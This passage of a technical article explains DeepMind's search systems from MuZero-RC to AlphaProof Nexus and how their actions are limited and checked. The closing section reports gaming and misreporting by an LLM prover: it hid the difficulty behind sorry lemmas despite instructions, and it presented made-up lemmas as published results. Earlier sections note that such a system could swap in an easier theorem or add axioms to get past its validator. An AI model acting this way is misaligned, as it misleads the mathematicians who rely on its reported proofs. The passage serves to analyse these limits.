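| Augmented MuZero-RC | 6.28% | 16.1% | 2.3% |

In one clip, the scene changed near the end. The standard software had used up its data budget by then and compressed the last frames badly, while MuZero-RC had saved some of its budget during the first 140 frames.

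But the savings shrink to 0.53% and 1.88% when quality is measured by VMAF, a metric designed to reflect how people perceive video. MuZero-RC had learned to improve PSNR, and most of its gain was in that metric.

The controller used 200 simulations per decision in training but none in these tests, because compression has to be fast. Once trained, it takes the setting that its policy network rates most probable. DeepMind's *MuZero’s first step from research into the real world* (2022) reports an average data saving of 4% after the system's launch on "a portion" of YouTube's live traffic. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune (2022) that the system was in use on most, but not all, of the site's videos.

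The five limits show that little of MuZero's reach came from new candidates. The candidate set is still short: the legal moves, at most 18 joystick actions in Atari, or 256 compression settings. MuZero learns its model of consequences, which can be wrong. The evaluator is the game's score or the comparison with past videos, but during a search MuZero relies on its value estimates, which it may now apply to states that match no real situation. The place of execution is the computer's memory until MuZero commits to an action.

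The biggest change is that the compression software applies MuZero-RC's settings automatically, whereas AlphaGo needed a person to place its stones. A bad setting can at worst blur a frame or waste data, but other users can connect the same algorithm to something more dangerous. Fortune reports that in late 2020 the US Air Force said it had used an open-source version of MuZero to control the radar on a modified U-2 aircraft.

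### Sampling moves when nobody can list them

Standard MuZero lists every action each time it adds a state to the tree, which stops working when an action has many parts. A simulated humanoid with 21 separate controls, each with only three settings, would have 3²¹, or about 10 billion, possible actions at every step.

Sampled MuZero, which Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2021), in *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces*, introduced, draws a small number K of actions from the policy network and searches only those. It has to adjust their prior probabilities, because the policy has already influenced which actions it drew. If β is the distribution it draws from and β̂ is the share of the K draws that went to each action, the search uses a prior proportional to

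(β̂ / β) · π,

where π is the policy's own probability. When the program draws directly from the policy, β equals π and the prior is simply β̂. Suppose the policy gives move A a probability of 0.6, and four draws produce A, A, B and C. The search then uses priors of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. If it used the policy's probabilities again, it would count the policy's preferences twice.

Hubert and colleagues prove that estimates from the sampled actions approach those from the full set as K, the number of samples, grows. The typical error shrinks with the square root of K, so halving it takes four times as many samples. Sampled MuZero played Go almost as well with 50 samples from the 362 possible moves as with a full search. In Ms. Pac-Man, sampling three of the 18 actions was nearly enough to match a full search, but sampling two was not. Sampled MuZero also learned to control the humanoid with 21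 controls from images alone, and another with 56. All of these tests were in simulation. On the hardest version of a benchmark that adds problems such as delays and incomplete observations, performance on a humanoid task fell from 289 points to about 1.

Sampling weakens the search's ability to find surprising moves. AlphaGo's search could eventually reach a move with a prior of one in ten thousand. If a program draws 50 moves from its policy, such a move has about a 0.5% chance of being among them. The search can't select a move it didn't draw, however good it is. Sampled MuZero adds random noise to the probabilities at the root so that unlikely moves are sometimes drawn.

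Designers can still limit the candidate set without listing its members. For the humanoid, they fix the form of an action, so the program can only output one value for each of the 21 controls. But a fixed form doesn't rule out harmful combinations of permitted values. Someone has to anticipate each harmful combination and write a check that the program can apply to every action it draws. AlphaProof, a later DeepMind system, similarly samples steps of mathematical proofs, which are written as text.

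## Writing algorithms as moves in a game: AlphaTensor and AlphaDev

MuZero outputs one move or setting at a time, each for a particular situation. AlphaTensor and AlphaDev, which DeepMind published in October 2022 and June 2023, instead produce reusable algorithms. Both use AlphaZero's method to play single-player games, choosing each move from a set that their designers defined. The list of moves in a finished game is the algorithm. AlphaTensor looks for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications, and AlphaDev looks for faster ways to sort short lists.

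### Matrix multiplication as a block of numbers

A matrix is a grid of numbers. Suppose two 2×2 matrices have entries a₁ to a₄ and b₁ to b₄, numbered row by row. Their product has the entries

c₁ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₃, c₂ = a₁b₂ + a₂b₄, c₃ = a₃b₁ + a₄b₃ and c₄ = a₃b₂ + a₄b₄.

These formulas take eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven:

| Product | Add to | Subtract from |
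|---|---|---|
| m₁ = (a₁ + a₄)(b₁ + b₄) | c₁, c₄ | |
| m₂ = (a₃ + a₄)b₁ | c₃ | c₄ |
| m₃ = a₁(b₂ − b₄) | c₂, c₄ | |
| m₄ = a₄(b₃ − b₁) | c₁, c₃ | |
| m₅ = (a₁ + a₂)b₄ | c₂ | c₁ |
| m₆ = (a₃ − a₁)(b₁ + b₂) | c₄ | |
| m₇ = (a₂ − a₄)(b₃ + b₄) | c₁ | |

For example, c₂ is m₃ + m₅, and the two a₁b₄ terms cancel to leave a₁b₂ + a₂b₄. Strassen's method needs more additions than the usual one, but when the entries are themselves large matrices, a multiplication takes far more computation than an addition. 4×4 matrices can be split into 2×2 blocks, and using the method both to combine the blocks and to multiply them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

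*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) turns the search for such algorithms into a game. The board is a tensor, which for 2×2 matrices is a 4×4×4 block of numbers. The cell (aᵢ, bⱼ, cₖ) starts at 1 if the product aᵢbⱼ is a term in the sum for cₖ and at 0 otherwise, so eight cells start at 1.

A move consists of three lists of small whole numbers, u, v and w, which describe one row of Strassen's table. The list u gives the combination of the a's, v gives the combination of the b's, and w gives the places where their product is used. The game then subtracts uᵢ × vⱼ × wₖ from every cell. Mathematicians call a block with entries of this form a rank-one term. The player wins by bringing every cell to zero, and each move adds one multiplication to the algorithm.

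The usual method clears one cell per move and takes eight moves. Strassen's m₃ corresponds to u = (1, 0, 0, 0), v = (0, 1, 0, −1) and w = (0, 1, 0, 1). As an opening move, it changes four cells:

| Cell | Before | Subtract | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a₁, b₂, c₂) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (a₁, b₂, c₄) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| (a₁, b₄, c₂) | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| (a₁, b₄, c₄) | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The move sets one cell to zero but makes three zero cells nonzero. It helps only because later moves set several cells to zero at once, so a player benefits from looking ahead.

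A finished game is always a correct algorithm. If the moves add up to the starting tensor T, then for every pair of matrices

Σᵣ wₖ⁽ʳ⁾ (Σᵢ uᵢ⁽ʳ⁾aᵢ)(Σⱼ vⱼ⁽ʳ⁾bⱼ) = Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼₖ aᵢbⱼ = cₖ,

where r counts the moves. The left side is what the algorithm computes, and the right side is the definition of the product. Nobody has to test the algorithm on example matrices, because the zeros on the board prove that it works for all of them.

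### How AlphaTensor plays

In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor's moves can contain only the numbers −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. A move for 4×4 matrices has 48 entries, so there are 5⁴⁸ (about 4 × 10³³) ways to fill it in. Fawzi and colleagues report more than 10¹² possible moves in most interesting cases, compared with hundreds in chess or Go. Like Sampled MuZero, AlphaTensor therefore searches only moves sampled from its policy network, with 32 draws per position.

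The player loses one point for each move. If the game reaches its move limit with numbers still on the board, the player also loses points based on an upper bound on the number of further moves needed to clear the board.

The team adapted AlphaZero to this game in two ways. Breaking a tensor down into few terms is hard, but building one from random terms is easy, so they built 5 million tensors this way and trained the network on them and their solutions. They also made the search optimistic by having it use the average of roughly the best quarter of the possible scores that AlphaTensor's value network predicts. This suits the task because the team needs only one excellent game to get a good algorithm.

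AlphaTensor also plays most of its games on versions of the starting tensor that describe the same multiplication in different coordinates, and the team converts the finished algorithms back afterwards. This gives the search more chances to find a short solution. It also widens the set of possible outputs. Fawzi and colleagues report finished algorithms containing −3 and −4, which AlphaTensor can't use in any move. The larger numbers are harmless here, but a limit on moves doesn't necessarily apply to the output if another step transforms it.

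### 47 multiplications

AlphaTensor rediscovered Strassen's method and the best known method for 3×3 matrices, which takes 23 multiplications. It reduced the record for multiplying a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix from 80 multiplications to 76. The team improved the records for more than 70 sizes up to 12×12 by combining AlphaTensor's algorithms.

The best-known result is an algorithm for 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, two fewer than Strassen's. It works in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. The rule makes the game easier to win, because any even number left in a cell counts as zero. Fawzi and colleagues tried to adapt their 47-multiplication algorithms to ordinary arithmetic by changing some of the 1s to −1s, but a constraint-solving program proved that no choice of signs would work. In ordinary arithmetic AlphaTensor only matched Strassen's 49, although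 it found more than 14,000 new ways to do so. (AlphaEvolve, a later DeepMind system, reached 48 for matrices of complex numbers.)

Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of entries can exclude efficient algorithms. For instance, the search might be unable to find a better method that needs a coefficient of ½.

In a separate experiment, the team rewarded AlphaTensor for how fast its algorithms ran on a graphics chip and on one of Google's AI chips. Whenever a game ended with a correct algorithm, a server compiled and timed it on large matrices. The resulting algorithms ran faster than Strassen's on the chip they were tuned for, but did less well on the other chip.

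This evaluator was much less reliable than the algebraic check. With a standard timing method, one algorithm's estimated advantage over Strassen's varied from 4% to 11.6%, mainly because the graphics chip kept changing its clock speed. The team reduced the noise by timing Strassen's method alongside each candidate and retesting the most promising candidates on up to 17 servers.

### AlphaDev adds one instruction at a time

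AlphaDev searches for programs in assembly language, the low-level instructions that a processor carries out one by one. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes training it mainly to write routines that sort lists of three to five numbers. Software that sorts long lists usually splits them into short pieces and calls small routines like these many times.

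At each turn, AlphaDev does the following:

1. It looks at the program so far and at what the processor's registers (small storage slots) and memory contain after the program has run on the test inputs.
2. It uses tree search to choose an instruction, such as copying a number, comparing two numbers, or copying one only if the last comparison came out a certain way.
3. It adds the instruction to the end of the program and runs the result on the test inputs.
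4. It receives a reward for correct outputs and for speed.

AlphaDev's designers removed instructions that the processor doesn't allow, such as comparing two memory locations directly. They also removed choices that only add duplicate programs. For example, AlphaDev must start using registers in a fixed order, because renaming them doesn't change what the program does.

To reward speed, AlphaDev can use either a program's length or its measured running time. Length is a good substitute for running time when the processor always runs the same instructions in the same order, but not when the program has branches, where the next instruction depends on the data. Among routines for lists of up to five numbers, Mankowitz and colleagues found that longer programs tended to run faster. For these routines, AlphaDev learns to predict the running time, so the team had to time fewer than 0.002% of the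 programs it generated.

The shortest programs it found compare with the best human ones as follows:

| Task | AlphaDev, instructions | Human benchmark, instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Sort exactly 3 numbers | 17 | 18 |
| Sort exactly 4 numbers | 28 | 28 |
| Sort exactly 5 numbers | 42 | 46 |
| Sort up to 3 numbers | 21 | 33 |
| Sort up to 4 numbers | 37 | 66 |
| Sort up to 5 numbers | 63 | 115 |

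AlphaDev's program for sorting three numbers saves one instruction in the step that computes the smallest of A, B and C. An earlier comparison has already ensured that B is no larger than C, so the program only needs to find the smaller of A and B. A brute-force check of about 10³² programs, which took more than three days even with shortcuts, confirmed that no program shorter than 17 instructions can sort three numbers.

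Learning was not essential for the simplest tasks. The team also ran a search that made random changes to a program and usually kept those that improved it. This search did worse than AlphaDev when it started from nothing, but when it started from a good human program, it found programs for sorting three, four and five numbers that were as short as AlphaDev's, using less computing. AlphaDev was clearly better on programs with branches.

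### Checking by tests

AlphaTensor's algebra covers every possible input, while AlphaDev relies on tests, which check only the inputs tried. This is a small disadvantage for tiny sorting routines. A program that only copies and compares numbers behaves the same way on 1, 2, 3 as on 10, 20, 30, so testing every possible ordering, including ties, is enough. AlphaDev's tests cover all 13 orderings of three numbers, all 75 of four and all 541 of five.

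The number of tests rises to 545,835 for eight numbers, too many to run after every move. Sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of compare-and-swap steps, have a well-known shortcut: if a network sorts every list of 0s and 1s, it sorts every list. Mankowitz and colleagues showed that this shortcut fails for assembly programs. They give a 26-instruction program that sorts all 16 lists of four 0s and 1s but not the list 4, 3, 2, 1. A search that tested only lists of 0s and 1s could have accepted this program as correct.

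The team fixed the problem by shrinking the candidate set. They proved that the shortcut is valid if every conditional copy meets an extra condition, and allowed only instructions that meet it. This reduced the tests for eight numbers to 256, at the risk of excluding some shorter programs. A version of AlphaDev with these changes, which used MuZero's learned model to save time, still found programs for six, seven and eight numbers that were one to three instructions shorter than the human ones.

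Tests give much weaker evidence when a task has too many possible inputs to test them all. AlphaDev also wrote a routine for decoding numbers in Protocol Buffers, Google's format for storing and sending data. The routine decoded single values about three times as fast as the human version. Its inputs are five bytes long, so there are about a trillion of them, and the team tested 80 that covered common uses. Mankowitz and colleagues report no errors, but passing 80 tests can't rule them out.

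### Into the C++ library

The sorting routines entered public software before DeepMind published either paper. Gelmi (2022) submitted them on 24 January 2022 to LLVM, an open-source project that maintains widely used programming tools. *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*, the submission, states that the functions came from reinforcement learning. Klauser (2022) recorded on 8 April that the change had gone into libc++, LLVM's standard library for C++. Mankowitz and colleagues estimate that programs call these routines trillions of times a day.

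The researchers worked out what AlphaDev's assembly programs did and rewrote them as the C++ code that LLVM received. For sorting five numbers, they chose a 43-instruction program over the 42-instruction one because it led to faster C++ code. AlphaDev's own tests came before this translation, so they couldn't catch a mistake in it. LLVM's reviewers examined the C++ version, and the submitted change also updated the library's tests.

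Mankowitz and colleagues summarise the gains as up to 70% for lists of five numbers and about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000. Their full results vary by processor and type of number. This table shows the change in running time for 32-bit whole numbers and for floats, which can hold fractions:

| Processor | Numbers | 5 elements | 262,144 elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Skylake | Whole | −70.9% | −1.0% |
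| Intel Skylake | Floats | −71.1% | +1.2% |
| ARMv8 | Whole | −61.0% | −1.7% |
| ARMv8 | Floats | −59.2% | −1.6% |
| AMD Zen 2 | Whole | −69.7% | no clear change |
| AMD Zen 2 | Floats | −78.6% | −0.8% |

Most of the gain on short lists probably comes from avoiding branches, which slow a processor down when it guesses wrongly which way they will go. The old library code used branches, but the human programs in AlphaDev's benchmark already avoided them. For example, AlphaDev only tied with the human benchmark for sorting four numbers, at 28 instructions, yet the new library routine took 58–70% less time than the old one on 32-bit whole numbers.

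Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, also questioned whether AlphaDev's routine for sorting three numbers was the fastest. He wrote a straightforward C++ version that compiles to 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's. In his test, AlphaDev's routine took about 6% longer. He did not claim that his code was original and thought someone had very likely written it before.

Others have tried AlphaDev's routines in different sorting methods. *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* (2025) reports consistent gains for merge sort from the routines for six to eight numbers, but no significant improvement from most of the routines for lists of varying length. An August 2024 simplification of libc++'s sorting code kept the branchless approach, according to LLVM's change log.

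### The limits on executable candidates

The five limits differ between the two systems mainly in how they check and run their candidates:

| Limit | AlphaTensor | AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate set | Sequences of moves with small whole-number entries | Sequences of permitted assembly instructions |
| Model of consequences | Subtraction, which is exact | Running the program, which is exact for the inputs tried |
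| Evaluator | An algebraic check and the number of moves, sometimes also running time | Tests, plus program length or running time |
| Place of execution | Computer memory, with separate servers for timing | A processor running unfinished programs throughout the search |
| Route to the world | Published algorithms | C++ code that people wrote, reviewed and released |

AlphaDev can only find out that a program is incorrect by running it, but its short list of instructions keeps this fairly safe. The sorting programs can copy numbers, compare them and jump to another instruction, but they cannot open a file or a network connection. Limiting the search space can therefore contain executable code, if the designers choose a narrow enough set of instructions.

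A routine made only of permitted instructions could still put two numbers in the wrong order, and in libc++ that mistake could have corrupted data in many other programs. The tests and human review had to prevent this.

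## Searching for proofs in Lean: AlphaProof and AlphaProof Nexus

AlphaDev's programs could contain only the instructions that its designers allowed. AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in July 2024, writes its moves as free text. Each move is a step of a mathematical proof in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that checks whether each step is valid. AlphaProof Nexus, which followed in May 2026, edits whole proof files.

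### A proof in Lean

To prove a theorem in Lean, a user writes the statement in Lean's language and then gives a series of commands called tactics. Each tactic changes the list of goals, which are the statements that still need a proof. This short example proves that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true:

```
theorem swap_example (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
  intro h
  constructor
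  · exact h.2
  · exact h.1
```

The symbol ∧ means "and", and → means "implies". Everything after "by" is a tactic:

| Tactic | What it does | Goals left |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P |
| intro h | Assumes P ∧ Q and names this assumption h | Q ∧ P |
| constructor | Splits the "and" into its two halves | Q; P |
| exact h.2 | Proves Q with the second half of h | P |
| exact h.1 | Proves P with the first half of h | none |

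As the tactics run, they build a proof term, which records the whole argument. Here the term amounts to "take h and return its second half, then its first". Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks the term against the rules of logic. Tactics can be complicated programs, and a bug in one could produce a faulty term, but the kernel would reject it. Anyone who trusts the kernel can therefore accept a proof without trusting the tactics or the system that chose them.

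Lean also has a placeholder called sorry, which closes any goal without proving it. Mathematicians use it to outline a proof and fill in the gaps later, but a finished proof can't contain it.

### How AlphaProof searches

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) treats proving a theorem as a single-player game. A position is the current list of goals with the available assumptions, and a move is a tactic. Each tactic loses one point, so shorter proofs score higher. A network with 3 billion parameters takes the position as text, suggests tactics, and estimates how many more the proof needs. The tree search works much like AlphaZero's, except in how it lists the moves at a new position. The network writes six tactics, Lean runs each one, and the search discards those that fail. If several lead to the same position, the search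 keeps one, preferring tactics that are short and quick to run.

AlphaProof takes the idea of sampling its moves from Sampled MuZero, which could never select a move it hadn't drawn. AlphaProof partly fixes this by drawing again at positions that the search keeps visiting. It draws six more tactics whenever

n ≤ 0.01 × N^0.6,

where n is the number of times it has drawn tactics at this position and N is the number of visits. A position therefore gets its second draw after about 2,150 visits and its third after about 6,840.

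The network influences the search mainly by determining which tactics enter the tree. Before using a tactic's probability in the selection rule, AlphaProof raises it to the power 1/200. A probability of 0.5 becomes 0.997, and a probability of one in ten thousand becomes 0.955, so the rule treats the two tactics almost alike. In AlphaGo, the search could take a long time to try a move with a low prior probability.

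Proofs also branch in a way that board games don't. At an ordinary position, AlphaProof needs only one tactic that works. But if a tactic splits a goal into several independent goals, as "constructor" does above, AlphaProof must prove all of them. It gives each goal its own branch and scores the split by its longest branch. The example proof uses four tactics but scores −3, because its last two tactics are on parallel branches. This scoring encourages AlphaProof to split a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

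After a proof splits into several goals, the search concentrates on the one that looks hardest, because the split is useless unless every goal can be proved. Suppose one goal seems to need three more tactics and another seven. AlphaProof converts an estimate of T tactics into a score of 0.99^(T−1), which gives 0.98 and 0.94. The search normally favours the higher score. After a split it uses one minus the score, so the harder goal has the higher value, 0.06 against 0.02.

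AlphaZero has to commit to a move before its opponent replies. AlphaProof has no opponent, and its software can restore any earlier position, so it keeps a single search tree until it finds a proof or runs out of computing time. Later provers use similar searches. The search in *Aristotle* (2025) can also take an informal proof as a guide, and the open prover in *NanoProof* (2026) follows AlphaProof's search closely.

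### Training on 80 million translated problems

AlphaProof's network first learned from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 human-written proof steps in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library.

To improve by trial and error, the network also needed problems to practise on. Unlike games of Go, which all start from the same empty board, each proof starts from a different theorem, and people had written far too few theorems in Lean. Hubert and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a version of Gemini, Google's LLM, to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. It turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million formal statements, including many translations of the same problem.

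For each attempt at one of these statements, AlphaProof chose at random whether to prove or disprove it. It learned from the tactics in successful proofs and disproofs and discarded failed attempts. It mostly practised on new problems and problems it solved only some of the time. Each recent failure on a problem increased the search time it got for that problem.

Many of the translations were wrong. In a test on 50 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students, the translator got 60% right on its first attempt, but only a third of the combinatorics problems. These errors did little harm in training, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove, and Lean checks the result just as strictly.

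AlphaProof can also train specifically for one very hard problem. Gemini writes variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. Other variants come from automatic changes to the assumptions or the goal. Promising variants serve as starting points for more, until there are hundreds of thousands. A copy of the network then trains on the variants and the original problem.

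The table shows how this helped on two sets of competition problems. A TPU is one of Google's AI chips, and Putnam is a competition for undergraduates in North America:

| Method and computing per problem | 258 past IMO problems | 189 Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
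| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Even with the largest budget, a thousand times the 12 TPU-hours, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the IMO problems in number theory but 20.3% of those in combinatorics. The IMO set leaves out geometry because Mathlib lacked many of the necessary definitions.

### The 2024 Olympiad

DeepMind fixed AlphaProof's settings before the 2024 IMO problems came out, then tested it on all six. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. One combinatorics problem was so hard to formalise that they hadn't managed it by the end of the first day.

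Several problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, for instance "find all functions such that...". For these, Gemini suggested 500 answers, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each one. It refuted 99% of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98% of those to Problem 2, but only 7% of those to Problem 6.

AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, each after two to three days of training on variants of the problem. One of the three was Problem 6, the hardest of the contest, which only five human contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate DeepMind system, solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving its formal version. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

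The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers graded the proofs under the official rules and gave all four full marks. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the systems together earned 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point below gold. The score is comparable to students' scores, but the time taken is not, because students have only two sessions of four and a half hours.

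### What a tactic can do

AlphaProof can propose any text its network can write, but the text is useful only if Lean accepts it. Lean has to run a tactic to determine its effect on the goals, and even a short tactic can do a lot of computation. Hubert and colleagues print AlphaProof's two-tactic proof of an inequality from the 2020 IMO. The first tactic applies a standard inequality from Mathlib. The second calls nlinarith, a program that searches for proofs of inequalities, and gives it a few expressions to try combining.

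Lean is a general programming language, so a tactic can also do things unrelated to proofs. For example, the run_tac tactic runs whatever Lean code follows it, and that code can write files. The kernel doesn't prevent this because it checks only the finished proof term, not what a tactic did while building it.

The paper by Hubert and colleagues describes several controls on tactics:

- A tactic succeeds only if it runs without error, doesn't use sorry and produces a term of the correct type.
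- A time limit stops tactics that run too long, and extra checks stop those that use too many resources.
- A cap on the size of numbers prevents runaway calculations with enormous ones.

These controls prevent crashes and endless calculations, but they don't stop a tactic from changing a file. The paper gives no list of permitted tactics and describes no sandbox, so it's unclear what such a tactic could have accessed. AlphaProof was unlikely to write one, because it learned from proofs, and a tactic that changes a file but not the goals loses a point and gains nothing. Containment by search space, however, would rule out such a tactic whatever the network had learned.

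The proof environment also contains two axioms, which are statements Lean accepts without proof. Either would make a real proof worthless if the proof relied on it. The first, internalSorry, closes any goal, and the environment uses it to set some goals aside while AlphaProof works on another. DeepMind's team declared it private, which limits where other code can refer to it, to discourage any other use. The second axiom lets AlphaProof replace a statement with its negation, so that it can use the same search to look for a disproof.

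A final check protects the result if this fails. DeepMind's software writes the full theorem and its proof to a file and runs Lean's standard command-line program on it. A further command checks that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, which mathematicians widely accept. A proof that relied on internalSorry would fail. The final check can't undo anything a tactic did during the search.

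### AlphaProof Nexus edits whole files

AlphaProof can write only the tactics for a fixed theorem. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) introduced AlphaProof Nexus, which gives an LLM the whole Lean file. A mathematician supplies the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof and marks the regions that the LLM may change. The LLM can add definitions, intermediate results called lemmas, and proof steps inside these regions. A second kind of marker encloses a value for the LLM to choose, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question.

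The simplest version works in a loop:

1. The LLM, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reads the file and edits it with a search-and-replace tool.
2. Lean compiles the file after each edit and returns any error messages to the LLM.
3. When the LLM ends its session, a validator called SafeVerify checks the file. If the file fails, the system goes back to the previous version.
4. If the file passes but still contains sorry, the LLM adds a comment on what it has learned, and a new session starts from there.

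The validator is needed because the LLM can write more than tactics. It could replace the theorem with an easier one, or add an axiom that makes the theorem trivial. SafeVerify compares the finished file with the original theorem and rejects unauthorised axioms.

More advanced versions let the LLM call AlphaProof to fill gaps. AlphaProof returns a proof, a disproof or a report of failure. A disproof shows that a lemma in the LLM's plan is false. In these calls AlphaProof runs a short search, typically of at most 400 simulations, without training on variants.

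One example is a question that Paul Erdős and three other mathematicians published in 1996, now Problem 125 in an online catalogue of Erdős's problems. Let A and B be the sets of whole numbers whose digits are all 0 or 1 in base 3 and base 4, respectively. The question is whether the sums of a number from A and a number from B have positive lower density, meaning that they make up at least some fixed positive share of the numbers up to N for every large enough N.

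In the run that Tsoukalas and colleagues describe, the LLM chose the answer "no" and wrote an outline of a proof. AlphaProof proved the simpler lemmas but not the one containing the main idea. The LLM then broke that lemma into smaller ones, and after more edits AlphaProof proved them all.

The argument uses the fact that some powers of 3 are close to powers of 4. Suppose 3^k and 4^m are both close to some large number M. The last k base-3 digits of a number in A contribute at most about M/2, since k ones in base 3 equal (3^k − 1)/2. The last m base-4 digits of a number in B contribute at most about M/3. The sum of the two numbers is therefore close to M times a smaller sum of the same kind, plus a remainder of at most about 5M/6. So moving to the larger scale multiplies the share of numbers that are such sums by at most about 5/6. Repeating this at larger and larger scales pushes the share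 towards zero.

### Open problems

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the most advanced version on all 353 Erdős problems that volunteers had formalised, out of more than 1,200 in the catalogue. It solved nine, including two that were parts of a question that had been open for 56 years.

The nine problems vary in importance. Two are variants of a catalogued problem, and Erdős didn't pose one of these. An unreleased OpenAI model independently solved another, and commenters pointed out that its solution also follows from an earlier published argument. Someone later noticed that a small change to a construction in the original paper would have answered the 56-year-old question. The proofs were still new, and Lean had checked every step, but some of the problems were probably open partly because few people had worked on them.

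Each solved problem cost a few hundred dollars in computing, excluding the cost of the 344 failures. A mathematician with new problems would have to pay for failures too, since nobody knows in advance which problems the system can solve.

The team also tested the system on 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a reference collection of number sequences and their known properties. Gemini picked the conjectures and translated them into Lean. The system proved 44 that people then judged to be correctly translated and previously unproven.

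In another project, the team used a value marker to let the system change the algorithm it was proving a theorem about. The algorithm repeatedly adjusts two sets of numbers, one to lower a quantity and the other to raise it. The marker enclosed the schedule that sets the size of these adjustments. The system found a new schedule and proved that, with it, the algorithm converges faster than mathematicians had previously shown.

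### Four agents compared

The team compared four versions of the system on the nine solved Erdős problems:

| Version | Calls AlphaProof | Shares drafts |
|---|---|---|
| A (basic) | No | No |
| B | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes |
| D (full) | Yes | Yes |

In versions C and D, several copies of the LLM share a pool of drafts and build on the best ones, as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve do with programs. Lean only checks whether a proof is complete, so a cheaper LLM ranks unfinished drafts by how promising they look.

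The basic version solved all nine problems. The full version was two to five times cheaper on two of the harder problems, including Problem 125, but about twice as expensive on the rest. AlphaProof alone solved none, even with about 64 TPU-hours per problem, though the team didn't let it train on variants. The basic version also solved none when it used smaller LLMs.

The comparison favours the full version in one way, because the team chose problems it had already solved. The basic version might have solved some of the 344 problems that the full version failed to solve, but nobody ran it on them. The results still suggest that most of the system's ability came from the LLM and Lean's error messages. Tsoukalas and colleagues say that simple loops did poorly on competition problems when they planned the project, but that LLMs have improved a lot since. They expect the full version's remaining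 advantage to shrink.

An outside test supports this. *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (Adamczewski, August 2026) reports that the best general-purpose model tested settled 147 of the same 492 conjectures, with a budget of $50 per attempt, and that all the experiments together settled 160. These numbers aren't directly comparable with DeepMind's 44, because Adamczewski counted any proof or disproof that Lean accepted, without checking the translations, while DeepMind counted only conjectures that passed human review.

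### Proofs of the wrong statement

Lean can check whether a proof establishes its formal statement, but not whether the statement means what its author intended. A mistranslation into Lean that did little harm in training can therefore lead to a false claim when someone reports the result.

Some of the errors are easy to miss. Hubert and colleagues had to correct a widely used set of test problems in which some statements were false and others had contradictory assumptions. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean would accept a proof that every number that is both less than 3 and greater than 5 equals 100.

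AlphaProof Nexus exposed two mistranslations of the word "density". The natural density of a set is the value that the share of numbers up to N belonging to the set settles on as N grows. If the share never settles on one value, the set has no natural density, but it still has a lower density and an upper density, the lowest and highest levels that the share keeps returning to. The formal versions of Problem 125 and part (i) of Problem 741 used natural density. After the system solved both, mathematicians changed them to lower and upper density, and the system solved the new versions too.

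In Problem 741(i), the choice of density reversed the answer. The problem concerns a set A for which the sums of two members have positive density. It asks whether A can always be split into two parts so that the sums within each part also have positive density. The system proved that the answer is no for natural density and yes for upper density. Lean correctly accepted both proofs, but only the second answers the question Erdős probably meant to ask.

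Some of the errors in the Lean versions of the OEIS conjectures were simple. One conjecture held that a certain sequence has a value for every positive n, but its Lean version also covered n = 0, and a model disproved that version by taking n = 0. In another case, according to a reader of Adamczewski's post, the AI had confused one sequence with another. Each disproof cost about a dollar or less. Adamczewski recommends being sceptical of any conjecture that a model resolves for less than $5, since a mistranslation often makes a hard problem easy.

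To guard against such errors, DeepMind had required AlphaProof Nexus to prove that the Lean definition of an OEIS sequence gave the correct first few terms before attempting a conjecture about it. This can catch a wrong definition, but not a misstated conjecture about a correctly defined sequence. AlphaProof can also check a machine translation by proving it equivalent to an expert's version. Hubert and colleagues did this to improve their translator, but this check works only if an expert has already written the correct statement.

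A person can also state a problem wrongly, even if it is then translated correctly. AlphaProof Nexus solved a problem about real-valued functions from a list by the mathematician Ben Green, who then explained that he had meant complex-valued functions. The system couldn't immediately solve the intended version, but numerical experiments suggested a counterexample, and the system proved that it worked.

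### What the failures looked like

Tsoukalas and colleagues also examined the highest-rated drafts for a sample of problems that the full version had failed to solve. Many drafts moved the whole difficulty into one lemma, which restated the original theorem in slightly different words and had `sorry` as its proof. The LLM kept doing this even when told not to. The researchers found that other drafts relied on lemmas that the LLM had made up but described as results from the literature.

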